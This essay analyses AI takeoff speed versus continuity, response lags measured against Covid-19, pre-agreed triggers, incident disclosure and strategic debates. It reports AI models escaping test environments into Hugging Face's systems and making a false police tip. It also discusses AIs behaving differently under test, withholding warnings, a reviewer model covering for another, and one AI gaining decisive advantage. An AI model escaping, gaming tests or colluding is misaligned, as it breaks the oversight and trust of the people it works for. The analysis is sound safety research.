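Anthropic and OpenAI moved the migration of their own systems up from "several years out" to the first half of 2027. If "several years" meant three, they have shortened the lag from between five and eight doublings to between one and one and a half.

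They could do this because a replacement already existed. The US standards agency NIST had started looking for post-quantum methods in 2016 and published its first standards in 2024. Ma (2026) explains in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that governments and businesses had been preparing for years for quantum computers that might one day break today's encryption. The danger came from AI instead, but most of the slow work was already done. If AI had found the same weaknesses in 2016, deciding to switch would have been just as easy, but there would have been no replacement ready.

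For some data, the switch to quantum-resistant encryption will come too late however fast it is. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages, which they could read later if they learn to break the encryption. The agency also warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. It wants operators to build systems that let them swap one algorithm for another. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes this ability as the real measure of readiness. The advice makes sense when nobody knows which algorithm will fail next, because it shortens the time needed to replace any algorithm later found to be weak.

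The companies say they told the government promptly, but they are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, so outsiders can't calculate how long the first steps took.

### Covid-19 as the comparison

The pandemic, which Yudkowsky brought up in the 2021 debate, is the best-documented case of a response lag set against an exponential.

The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on January 30, 2020. On March 11 its director-general said that cases outside China had risen 13-fold in two weeks, which means they had doubled about every four days. The United States declared a national emergency on March 13. At that rate, cases would double about 11 times in the six weeks between the two declarations. Most of the delay was in deciding rather than noticing, because the WHO had raised the alarm when there were only about a hundred confirmed cases outside China.

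In *Differential effects of intervention timing on COVID-19 spread in the United States*, Pei, Kandula and Shaman (2020) estimated the effect of earlier action. They fitted a model of transmission within and between US counties to reported cases, deaths and data on people's movements, then reran it with the same control measures starting one or two weeks earlier. In the first version of the study, released in May 2020, starting one week earlier would have prevented about 36,000 deaths by May 3, or 55% of the total. Starting two weeks earlier would have prevented about 54,000, or 83%. By these estimates, each week of delay multiplied the deaths by between two and three.

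The simulation assumes that people would have followed the rules just as well two weeks earlier, when few Americans had died. That is doubtful. More generally, acting on an exponential trend works best early, but that is when there is the least visible damage to justify it.

People also tend to underestimate how much damage is coming when it grows exponentially. Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975), in *Misperception of exponential growth*, gave participants figures such as a pollution index of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years, and asked them to predict the index five years later. Each figure is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is about 22,000. It wasn't unusual for two-thirds of the participants to guess less than a tenth of the correct value. The errors were larger when growth was faster. Neither an explanation of exponential growth nor daily experience with growth processes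 improved the estimates.

Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, were more hopeful about correcting the error. They ran three studies with Americans in late March 2020. In the first, participants tended to see the spread of the virus as linear. In the other two, participants who were warned against this mistake gave higher estimates of future growth than the others, and supported social distancing more strongly as a result. The two papers don't really conflict, since a warning can raise people's estimates without making them accurate. But Lammers and colleagues measured opinions shortly after the warning, and nobody has shown that more accurate estimates make governments act sooner.

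This bias is probably a bigger obstacle among voters and legislators than among people who forecast AI. Cotra and the AI Futures Project both assumed exponential growth or faster, but progress still outpaced their forecasts because the growth rate changed.

The comparison with Covid-19 is imperfect in several ways, some of which suggest that AI will be easier to respond to. AI doublings take about 35 times as long as those of the early pandemic. In the six weeks a government might need to decide, the virus would double 11 times, while AI would go through a third of a doubling. Institutions that did very badly at tracking something that doubled every four days may manage to track something that doubles every four months.

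Other differences make AI harder to respond to than a virus. Infections lead to deaths in a fairly stable proportion, so health officials could forecast deaths from case counts, while nobody knows how harm depends on an AI's time horizon. Officials also had centuries-old remedies, such as isolating the sick. Companies profit from more capable AI and will resist being slowed down, whereas spreading a virus makes nobody money. An AI, unlike a virus, can also recognise a test and behave differently during it.

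The most important difference is that late action against Covid-19 still saved lives. Countries that didn't act in March could act in April, and vaccines were useful even when they arrived at the end of the year. The pandemic shows how much harm each week of delay can do when a quantity is growing exponentially, but we can learn little from it about mistakes that people can't undo.

### Triggers agreed in advance

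The simplest way for people to decide faster is to agree beforehand to take a particular action if a measurement passes a certain value.

During the pandemic, Germany tried deciding in advance when to act. In March 2021 its federal and state leaders agreed on an "emergency brake" that would bring restrictions back wherever infections exceeded 100 per 100,000 people in a week. Several states then put off applying it as their numbers rose. In April the federal parliament made the brake automatic for any district that had been above 100 for three days in a row. Infections soon fell, but vaccination was picking up at the same time, so it is hard to say how much the brake contributed. The March agreement shows more clearly that setting a threshold doesn't prevent delay when leaders can still choose whether to follow it.

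AI companies' promises to police themselves have the same weakness. ABC News reports that in September 2026 the heads of the leading companies signed an agreement at the White House to do so, which President Trump called "morally binding". Such an agreement is quick to make, but there is little reason to expect it to speed up a company's response unless a specified measurement triggers it and someone outside the company can insist on it.

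A trigger also can't work faster than the measurement it depends on. Germany counted infections every day, but Anthropic's threshold for AI research depends on a rate of progress that METR could estimate only roughly. A company and its critics can argue about such an estimate for months, delaying the response that the trigger was meant to speed up.

One remedy is to act when the upper limit of the estimate, rather than the central estimate, passes the threshold. METR's central estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was about 12 hours, with an upper limit of 66 hours. If the uncertainty stayed that large and the horizon doubled every 4.3 months, a trigger tied to the upper limit would go off about ten months before one tied to the central estimate. It would also produce more false alarms, and a company that has paused unnecessarily may not want to pause again. Whether a false alarm is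 worse than a late response depends on the action. A false alarm that leads to extra tests does little harm, so a low threshold is easy to defend for testing but harder to defend for a halt in development.

Evidence that triggers would help with AI is therefore mostly indirect. The arguments for them are good, but the German case suggests that triggers save time only if they oblige reluctant people to act.

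### Earlier and wider disclosure

In at least one case, one company's disclosure led directly to another company discovering incidents of its own. OpenAI announced on July 21, 2026 that its models had escaped from a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic says it began reviewing its own tests two days later and stopped all its cyber evaluations that same day. By the next day it had identified three incidents among 141,006 test runs, and it started notifying those affected the following Monday. The earliest incident dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months before Anthropic found it within three days of OpenAI's announcement.

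Outside scrutiny helped again in August. Anthropic's staff found the January intrusion only when they were gathering material to share with METR and came across transcripts that their first search had missed.

Deadlines could get companies to report breaches sooner after discovering them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asks for a first report to the authorities within five days of learning about a serious cybersecurity breach. A similar rule in Australia would have brought OpenAI's message forward from September 10 to about August 17, saving 24 of the 92 days, but it would not have shortened the earlier 54 days. A deadline that runs from discovery might even discourage companies from looking for breaches, since they would only have to report the ones they find.

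OpenAI has since promised Australia that it will report incidents immediately. Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business* quotes consultant Des Viranna, who welcomed the commitments but complained that OpenAI made them only after the event, when a parliament asked.

The recipients of warnings also need to notice them sooner. A warning sent to a public inbox can go unread for a day and a half, or longer over a holiday. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that after the July break-in, the company changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a staff member within minutes on any day of the week. A government agency could make the same inexpensive change for messages from AI companies.

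The two companies had a good reason not to publish how their models found the weaknesses in cryptography, because that information would help attackers. There seems to be less reason to keep the public from knowing when governments were told about incidents that have already been fixed. Those dates would let outsiders see whether the delays are getting shorter.

### AI-assisted defence

If AI speeds up events, it may also speed up the people who have to respond to them. The evidence is strongest for noticing problems. After it found the January intrusion, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first pass had flagged. At one minute each, a person would need about 80 working years to review those. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious.

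That is a useful check, but it shows only that the method catches the kinds of incidents people already knew about. Anthropic's first search had also relied on AI agents, and it had missed the transcripts with the fourth incident. The company found the false police tip only on September 28, weeks after it had reported on the larger search. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) rates that incident and similar ones as much less severe than the break-ins. A deeper problem is that having Claude review Claude depends on the reviewer not being inclined to cover for the model under review, and nobody can yet be sure of that for much more capable systems.

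AI can also find flaws in software before attackers use them. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a competition for this that ended in August 2025. In the final, the teams' AI systems searched widely used open-source programs into which the organisers had inserted flaws. They found 54 of these flaws and repaired 43, taking 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers hadn't inserted. Models have improved a great deal since then, so current systems could probably do much better.

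The discovery of the cryptographic weaknesses is a more recent example of the same approach. Anthropic and OpenAI test whether a model can find such weaknesses before they release it, reasoning that early discovery gives defenders time to act. This advantage lasts only until another developer's model can make the same discovery, and the companies point out that not all developers are American. If a rival is one doubling behind, defenders have four to seven months.

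Finding a flaw and writing a patch are the parts of fixing software that AI speeds up most. Somebody still has to install the patch, and many organisations put this off because an update can break something they depend on. The hackers who entered Equifax in May 2017 used a flaw for which a patch had been available since March. Even if an AI had written that patch in 45 minutes, it would not have prevented the breach, because Equifax had not installed it.

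## Which strategic conclusions depended on continuity and which on speed

A long response lag does more harm to strategies that leave work to be done during takeoff than to those that aim to finish the work beforehand or prevent takeoff altogether. Writers have usually chosen among these strategies by asking whether takeoff would be "slow" or "fast", and they have used those words for smoothness as well as speed. To find out whether a recommendation depends on smoothness or speed, one can change one and hold the other fixed.

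Suppose AI becomes a thousand times more capable over three years, growing tenfold each year. If the whole rise came at once at the end of the three years, only the shape of the growth would change. Smooth growth to the same level over 30 years or three months would change only the speed.

| Recommendation | Three years, with one jump at the end | Smooth, over 30 years or three months | What it depends on |
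|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for warnings before acting | Warnings may never come | Warnings leave years to act, or only weeks | Shape for whether they come, speed for whether they help |
| Solve technical problems in advance | Much more important | Less important over 30 years, more over three months | Both |
| Build the capacity to steer policy | Harder to win support for | People can build it along the way over 30 years, but need it beforehand for three months | Mostly speed |
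| Release systems step by step | Teaches little about the last step | Works over 30 years, fails over three months | Both |
| Start early so that takeoff is slow | Gives researchers little to study in the extra time | Adds little if takeoff lasts three months anyway | Mostly speed |
| Halt development worldwide | Strengthens a case that doesn't need it | Changes how soon a halt must be ready | Mostly the difficulty of alignment |
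| Use a broad mix of measures | Loses help from AI just below the dangerous level | Favours quick measures and slowing AI down if growth is fast | Shape for some measures, speed for others |
| Prepare for one actor to gain a decisive lead | Even a short lead is enormous while it lasts | A six-month lead means little over 30 years and a great deal over three months | Either one, and how well the leader keeps secrets |

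### What only a jump takes away

Fast, smooth progress shortens the warning time but can't eliminate it, while a jump can. In the smooth three-year case, people have a system a tenth as capable as the final one a year before the final one arrives. They have it ten years ahead if the same progress takes 30 years, and one month ahead if it takes three months. If progress jumps past that level, they never have it. If the jump covers the whole gap between the first clear warning and the point of no return, people have no time to correct mistakes, whatever the growth rate.

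*Continuity Assumptions* illustrates the difference between discontinuous and very fast progress with two cliffs, a true step and a very steep continuous curve. The two look alike from a distance, but the post treats them as fundamentally different. It attributes many disagreements about AI safety to different intuitions about which kind of world we live in.

The forum post *takes on takeoff* lists practical consequences of a jump. A jump may leave little time between a warning and the end, or even "negative time", which presumably means the warning comes too late. It also makes it harder to coordinate a slowdown and to know when the danger is close. Methods in which an AI supervises a slightly smarter one stop working, because the next system is much smarter.

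Fast, smooth growth also leaves less time to respond after a warning and makes a slowdown harder to coordinate. But it needn't stop a slightly weaker AI from supervising a stronger one. If each model is twice as capable as the last, the supervisor is equally far behind whether new models appear every two years or every week, though people would have less time to check the supervisor's work.

Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* lists its own strategic conclusions about faster takeoffs. Since his model contains no jumps, they all follow from having less time. He expected a faster takeoff to bring shorter warnings, fewer competitors, and less time for weaker AI to change the world before AGI, for example by shifting the balance between attack and defence in cyberspace. The more the world changes before AGI, the more useful general influence is compared with a specific plan.

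None of this makes warnings certain on a smooth curve, since an AI that waits for its chance could withhold them.

### Technical work in advance, or the capacity to steer

In 2022, Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten how the debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano affects what people should work on. If takeoff is slow, everyone can see that something huge is happening before the situation becomes desperate. Researchers can test AI systems slightly below human level, and governments can get involved, but so many companies and states will be competing that nobody controls the outcome. If takeoff is fast, most people will still think transformative AI is thirty years away when it arrives. Researchers will have had to prepare all the theory without trial and error, and whoever has the first such AI controls what happens next. Alexander concluded that the slower the takeoff people expect,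 the less they should work on getting every technical detail right in advance and the more they should build the capacity to steer government and corporate policy.

He described slow takeoff as a gradual exponential curve and fast takeoff as a sudden leap, so his comparison changes both continuity and speed. A smooth takeoff lasting three months would combine the difficulties of both scenarios. Researchers would have systems just below human level to study, but perhaps only a month to study them, so they would need most of their methods ready beforehand. Several companies might be within weeks of each other, so somebody would have to restrain them all, but no government could pass a new law in time, given that the EU needed 64 months to get from a proposal to enforcement.

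Alexander's rule would therefore mislead anyone who applied it to a fast but smooth takeoff. Such a takeoff calls for technical work in advance, and also for policy work, because governments could use only powers they already had, such as the European Commission's power to restrict a model's sale.

Shlegeris drew a similar contrast in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* (2022). He argued that in a fast takeoff, the danger never looks much more obvious than it already did, so the people who worry about it early will do most of the alignment research and should just try to solve the technical problem. In a slow takeoff, weaker systems show many of the same problems, and companies assign many researchers to those problems. People who start early should then look for whatever the later researchers will miss.

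His example was using existing models to help evaluate new ones. He had come to think that companies would obviously do the simple version without prompting, so early work on it was most useful as an attempt to find the method's limits. Choosing a research project in this world means predicting "what things will be obvious to whom when".

The chance to see problems in weaker systems first depends mainly on continuity. By 2026 many problems had appeared this way. For example, agents had broken into real computer systems, and their developers could investigate why. Whether companies can solve such problems before the next system arrives depends on speed. If takeoff is smooth but fast, early researchers would probably do best to start on the work that takes longest and leave the quicker work to the larger workforce that comes later.

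### Releasing systems step by step

OpenAI explicitly bases its release policy on continuity. *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected AGI to arrive in a discontinuous moment. It believed it could only practise for that moment by treating weak systems with outsized caution, so it initially withheld its language model GPT-2. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, developers learn from the current system how to make the next one safe, and releasing the current one helps them learn.

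MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, which gives its author's opinion and not necessarily the institute's, objects that progress can follow a trend and still lead somewhere terrible, and that being able to predict an insane situation doesn't make it safer. The author suspects OpenAI of using "continuous" to mean something like "slow and gradual", even though OpenAI expects the world after AGI to differ more from today's world than today's differs from that of the 1500s. The author reads OpenAI as predicting centuries of change within a few years. This slightly overstates OpenAI's prediction, because OpenAI expects the transformation to start within a few years but gives no date for its end.

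MIRI's objection is right about time, but lessons are still more likely to carry over between similar systems. OpenAI's policy depends on both time and similarity, because lessons from the last release would apply poorly after a jump in capabilities and would come too late in a smooth three-month takeoff.

*Core Assumptions About AGI Development*, a summary of a report on AGI safety, assumes that general capabilities will not make large jumps if computing power and research effort increase smoothly. Capabilities could still rise extremely fast without violating this assumption if AI multiplied research effort a thousandfold in three months. The summary separately considers an acceleration that could leave "very little calendar time to notice and react to issues", and proposes using AI to speed up safety work in response.

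OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a recent example of learning from use. During limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, staff saw failures that the company's tests had missed. They paused access, built new tests and better monitoring, and then restored limited access. OpenAI took this as support for releasing systems step by step, and it is good evidence that limited use can reveal problems. But the policy works only if developers are willing to pause between steps to fix those problems, which is harder when rivals are advancing quickly.

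### OpenAI's case for starting early

The company's 2023 strategy also addressed when takeoff should begin. In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that many people there thought the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds". *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the premises:

1. A slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a fast, discontinuous one.
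2. It is more likely if it starts early. Only a few companies then have to coordinate, most of them Western and relatively cautious, and there is less of a "compute overhang".
3. A month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it. Researchers can study powerful systems, governments can respond to what they see, and the public can adapt.
4. People can get through such a takeoff safely.

A compute overhang is computing power that developers could use for AI but don't yet. Once they find a good use for a hundredfold overhang, they could scale up a hundredfold as fast as they could put the chips to work, instead of taking two years at tenfold growth per year. An overhang can therefore make takeoff both faster and more abrupt.

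The reconstruction accepts that a late start would be better if takeoff were then equally slow. Its case for an early start is that waiting makes a slow takeoff less likely. Suppose an early start costs *a* months of preparation but adds *b* months to takeoff, and each month during takeoff is worth *v* months beforehand. Starting early is worthwhile if

b · v > a.

One reader guessed that a pause gains six months now but loses three months later. If so, pausing is a mistake if a later month is worth more than twice as much as a month now. Another reader thought a later month was worth about 10 times as much for alignment research.

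Both *b* and *v* could be much smaller than the argument requires. If all the progress comes in one jump, researchers have no powerful systems to study during the extra months, and *v* falls towards 1. If AI speeds up its own development so much that takeoff lasts three months whenever it starts, *b* can't be large. *Planning for AGI and beyond* itself expects change to come "pretty quickly in the final stages", even if the transition starts slowly.

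Critics also objected that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. A numerical example in the same discussion has two equally likely worlds. In one, takeoff is fast and alignment is hard, so companies that accelerate reduce the chance of survival from 1% to zero. In the other, overhangs matter and alignment is only tricky, so acceleration raises the chance from 5% to 50%. The average chance of survival is 25% with acceleration and 3% without it. But the numbers are invented, and nearly all the advantage comes from assuming that acceleration makes survival ten times as likely in the second world.

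*Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* argues that Altman's own plans cast doubt on the overhang premise. If developers use new chips as soon as factories make them, the chips don't create an overhang, but they do speed up AI progress, which is hardly better for someone who wants a slow takeoff.

*Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* questions the view that time before takeoff is worth little. If takeoff started later, existing AI would have time to spread through the economy and could help governments make better decisions. It could also help people spread misinformation or develop biological weapons, but according to the essay, the benefits would probably outweigh the harms. If so, slow adoption would be a reason for takeoff to start later, since institutions that take years to use a new tool would need those years before takeoff began.

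### A worldwide halt or a broad mix of measures

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the race to superintelligence, and Collier reads their case for a halt as depending on a radical discontinuity. According to Collier, they would make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, though the largest training runs use tens of thousands of chips. Collier attributes this proposal to their specific belief that the danger would come from a single AI that no other system could monitor or counter, and that could improve its own code so much that its computing power would hardly matter.

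Rob Bensinger of MIRI disputes this in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He accepts that nobody can be certain progress will be fast or uneven, and says the book leaves the question out because it isn't very relevant to its thesis. He thinks more time would help, but only as much as having ten years instead of one would have helped alchemists turn lead into gold.

A calculation shows how people can look at the same curve and disagree about a halt. The table gives the chance that researchers fail to learn to align superintelligence by the end of takeoff, assuming they have a fixed chance of succeeding each year.

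| Chance of success each year | Failure over three months | Failure over three years | Failure over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.7% | 97% | 74% |
| 30% | 91% | 34% | Less than 0.01% |

Someone who believes the top row would want a halt at any of these speeds, while someone who believes the bottom row would want one for a three-month takeoff but not a 30-year one. Speed determines how long researchers have, whereas a jump would lower their chance of success each year by removing systems they could have learned from. The case for a halt at every speed therefore depends on how hard alignment is. Collier is right that continuity affects this, but Bensinger could accept that progress will be perfectly smooth and still believe the top row.

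MacAskill replied to Bensinger that the risk of an AI takeover is high but not extremely high, perhaps between 1% and 40%. He favours an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach of many technical and political measures that each help a bit, including ways to slow an intelligence explosion. He worries that a message centred on a global halt will make people neglect easier measures or give up. It could also lead them to centralise AI development so much that a few people could misuse it to seize power.

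MacAskill proposes his mix of measures while expecting "massive acceleration", which he calls the key challenge. His best guess is that fully automated AI research would bring three to five years of progress in one year, and he gives a 10 to 20% chance to much larger explosions. Under his best guess, a measure that took a year to work would take effect after at least three years' worth of progress. The faster he expects growth to be, the more of the mix should consist of work done beforehand and ways to slow AI down. A jump would instead remove the help of AI systems just short of the dangerous level.

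MacAskill also leans towards speeding AI up slightly now, for reasons close to OpenAI's. He thinks an earlier intelligence explosion would have less computing power to draw on and might take longer, and that society would become aware of it sooner. He says he goes back and forth on this.

MacAskill and Bensinger disagree less about slowing down than their first exchange suggested. MacAskill wrote that the option to slow AI development in future would be extremely valuable. Bensinger had argued that anyone who wants that option should push now for measures such as monitoring computing power. Speed makes this urgent, because governments can't set up international monitoring during a takeoff of a few months. Kokotajlo's group has since proposed its own way to delay superintelligence. In its *AI 2040* roadmap, which Lawfare discussed with him, the United States and China make their AI research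 highly transparent so that neither feels it has to race.

### When a small lead becomes decisive

If one company is ahead and its rivals follow the same path after a fixed delay, the size of its advantage depends on both the shape and the speed of progress.

| Path to a thousandfold rise | Greatest advantage of a one-week lead | Greatest advantage of a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth over 30 years | 1.004-fold | 1.12-fold |
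| Smooth over three years | 1.05-fold | 3.2-fold |
| Smooth over three months | 1.7-fold | 1,000-fold |
| One jump | 1,000-fold | 1,000-fold |

A one-week lead gives the leader an enormous advantage only if AI capabilities jump suddenly, and that advantage lasts just a week. A leader with a six-month lead can get just as far ahead in a smooth takeoff.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that smooth progress could still let one AI project, or one AI, gain a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defines as a lead large enough to make complete world domination possible. Kokotajlo started from Christiano's remark that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and still gave this outcome at least a 30% chance.

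He thought that at several points in the past 300 years, the leading country could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should give the same advantage. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology, and secrets might not leak much faster than they do now. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but still took four more years to build a bomb.

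Kokotajlo later withdrew an important step, explaining in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. A company that is 300 ideas ahead of a rival gaining 100 ideas a year has a three-year lead. If the rival speeds up to 1,000 ideas a year, a 300-idea lead lasts less than four months.

He compared the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one of which started three seconds earlier. If both rely on their own engines, the distance between them grows but the first car stays three seconds ahead. If a strong wind supplies 90% of the acceleration for both, the first car's lead in seconds becomes much smaller. The wind represents discoveries that everyone can use.

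This largely cancels the effect of speed. When progress becomes ten times faster, a leader needs a lead only a tenth as long to dominate, but it is no closer to domination if its actual lead also shrinks to a tenth. Speed helps the leader only if the leader keeps enough of its discoveries secret to maintain its lead in calendar time, as the table above assumes.

Kokotajlo still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive and that such leads were common. He also thought that a company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff would probably gain a decisive advantage. Christiano agreed that a major power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company wouldn't have to fight its government if it could take it over through AI-assisted lobbying and activism.

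People who want to prevent a decisive lead should therefore watch secrecy as well as the growth curve. AI companies already keep a lot secret, as Anthropic did with much of METR's evidence about its progress.

### Christiano's test measures speed

The words "slow" and "fast" in much of this debate come from Christiano, who calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. A perfectly smooth curve can fail this test, even though the test sounds like a check for jumps.

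Suppose the growth rate of world output rises steadily by a factor of *m* each year. Output doubles in the four years before its first one-year doubling only if

m + m⁻⁴ ≤ 2,

which means that *m* can be at most about 1.93. If the growth rate takes 13 months or more to double, takeoff counts as slow. If it doubles every six months, output rises by only 26% in the four years before the first one-year doubling, so takeoff counts as fast although the curve has no jumps or kinks.

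A path with sudden jumps can also pass the test. If growth jumped overnight from 3% to 20% a year, stayed there for four years and then jumped to 100%, output would double over those four years and takeoff would count as slow. The test measures a kind of speed, but it is the speed at which economic growth accelerates, not the speed at which AI capabilities rise.

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* restates the test as the ratio of one doubling time of output to the next. He calls takeoff fast if the ratio reaches 4 and slow if it stays at 2 or below. If output now doubles in 24 years and each later doubling takes 1/*R* as long as the one before, all the later doublings together take 24/(*R* − 1) years, which is 24 years if *R* is 2, eight if it is 4 and about three and a half if it is 8. Davidson's best guess was that a couple of ratios would be 3 or 4 and the rest slightly below 2, but he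 gave more than a 20% chance to a ratio above 8. By his figures, the ratios were between 2 and 3 from 1100 to 1913 and have been below 2 since.

Some forecasters conclude that short timelines now imply a fast takeoff. For takeoff to count as slow, world output must double over four years before it first doubles in a single year. If the one-year doubling happens in 2031, output must already have doubled between the start of 2027 and the end of 2030. That requires growth of about 19% a year, starting almost immediately, and the 2026 adoption figures show no sign of it. Conversely, someone confident that a four-year doubling will come first should expect the most powerful AI to arrive later.

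Others say the slow-takeoff side has largely won the argument, because useful AI arrived long before superintelligence and already does part of the work of AI research. They find it hard to imagine a critical threshold between automating 99.99% of that work and automating all of it. Their opponents reply that hard-takeoff proponents mainly expected sudden change once AI could improve itself without people, so smooth progress before that point is weak evidence against a hard takeoff.

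Both claims can be true, because they concern different properties. So far gradualists have mostly been right that progress would be smooth, even as AI has begun to speed up its own development. They may still be wrong by Christiano's test, because AI is advancing much faster than it is changing the economy.

### The dispute over the word "slow"

Raemon complained in 2024 that forum writers were still using "slow takeoff" for a takeoff that might take less calendar time than a "fast" one. In a smooth takeoff, each improvement in AI helps produce the next, whereas in a sharp takeoff people hardly use AI to develop AI until near the end, so early progress is slower. Davidson also concludes in his report that if the difficulty of building AGI is fixed, a faster takeoff means a later AGI, because the systems before it do less to speed up research.

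Raemon expected the term to mislead policymakers into thinking they had plenty of time, and offered to bet that this would have real consequences. Raemon proposed "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", as replacements. "Continuous" and "discontinuous" would also do, but Raemon doubted that people would keep using such long words.

Critics answered that few people outside the forum would ever notice which terms its members used, and that changing an established term has drawbacks too. One reader disagreed with Raemon's reading of "fast" and thought the usual terms made sense, because the word naturally described the slope of the curve. The same reader suggested using "rapid" or "gradual" for the predicted takeoff and "soon" or "late" for its start.

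People disagree about what "fast" naturally means, which supports Raemon's complaint, but the proposed words solve only part of the problem. "Smooth" and "sharp" describe the shape of a takeoff but not how long it lasts. "Soon" and "late" help describe when it starts. "Gradual" can mean either smooth or slow, so it brings back the original confusion.
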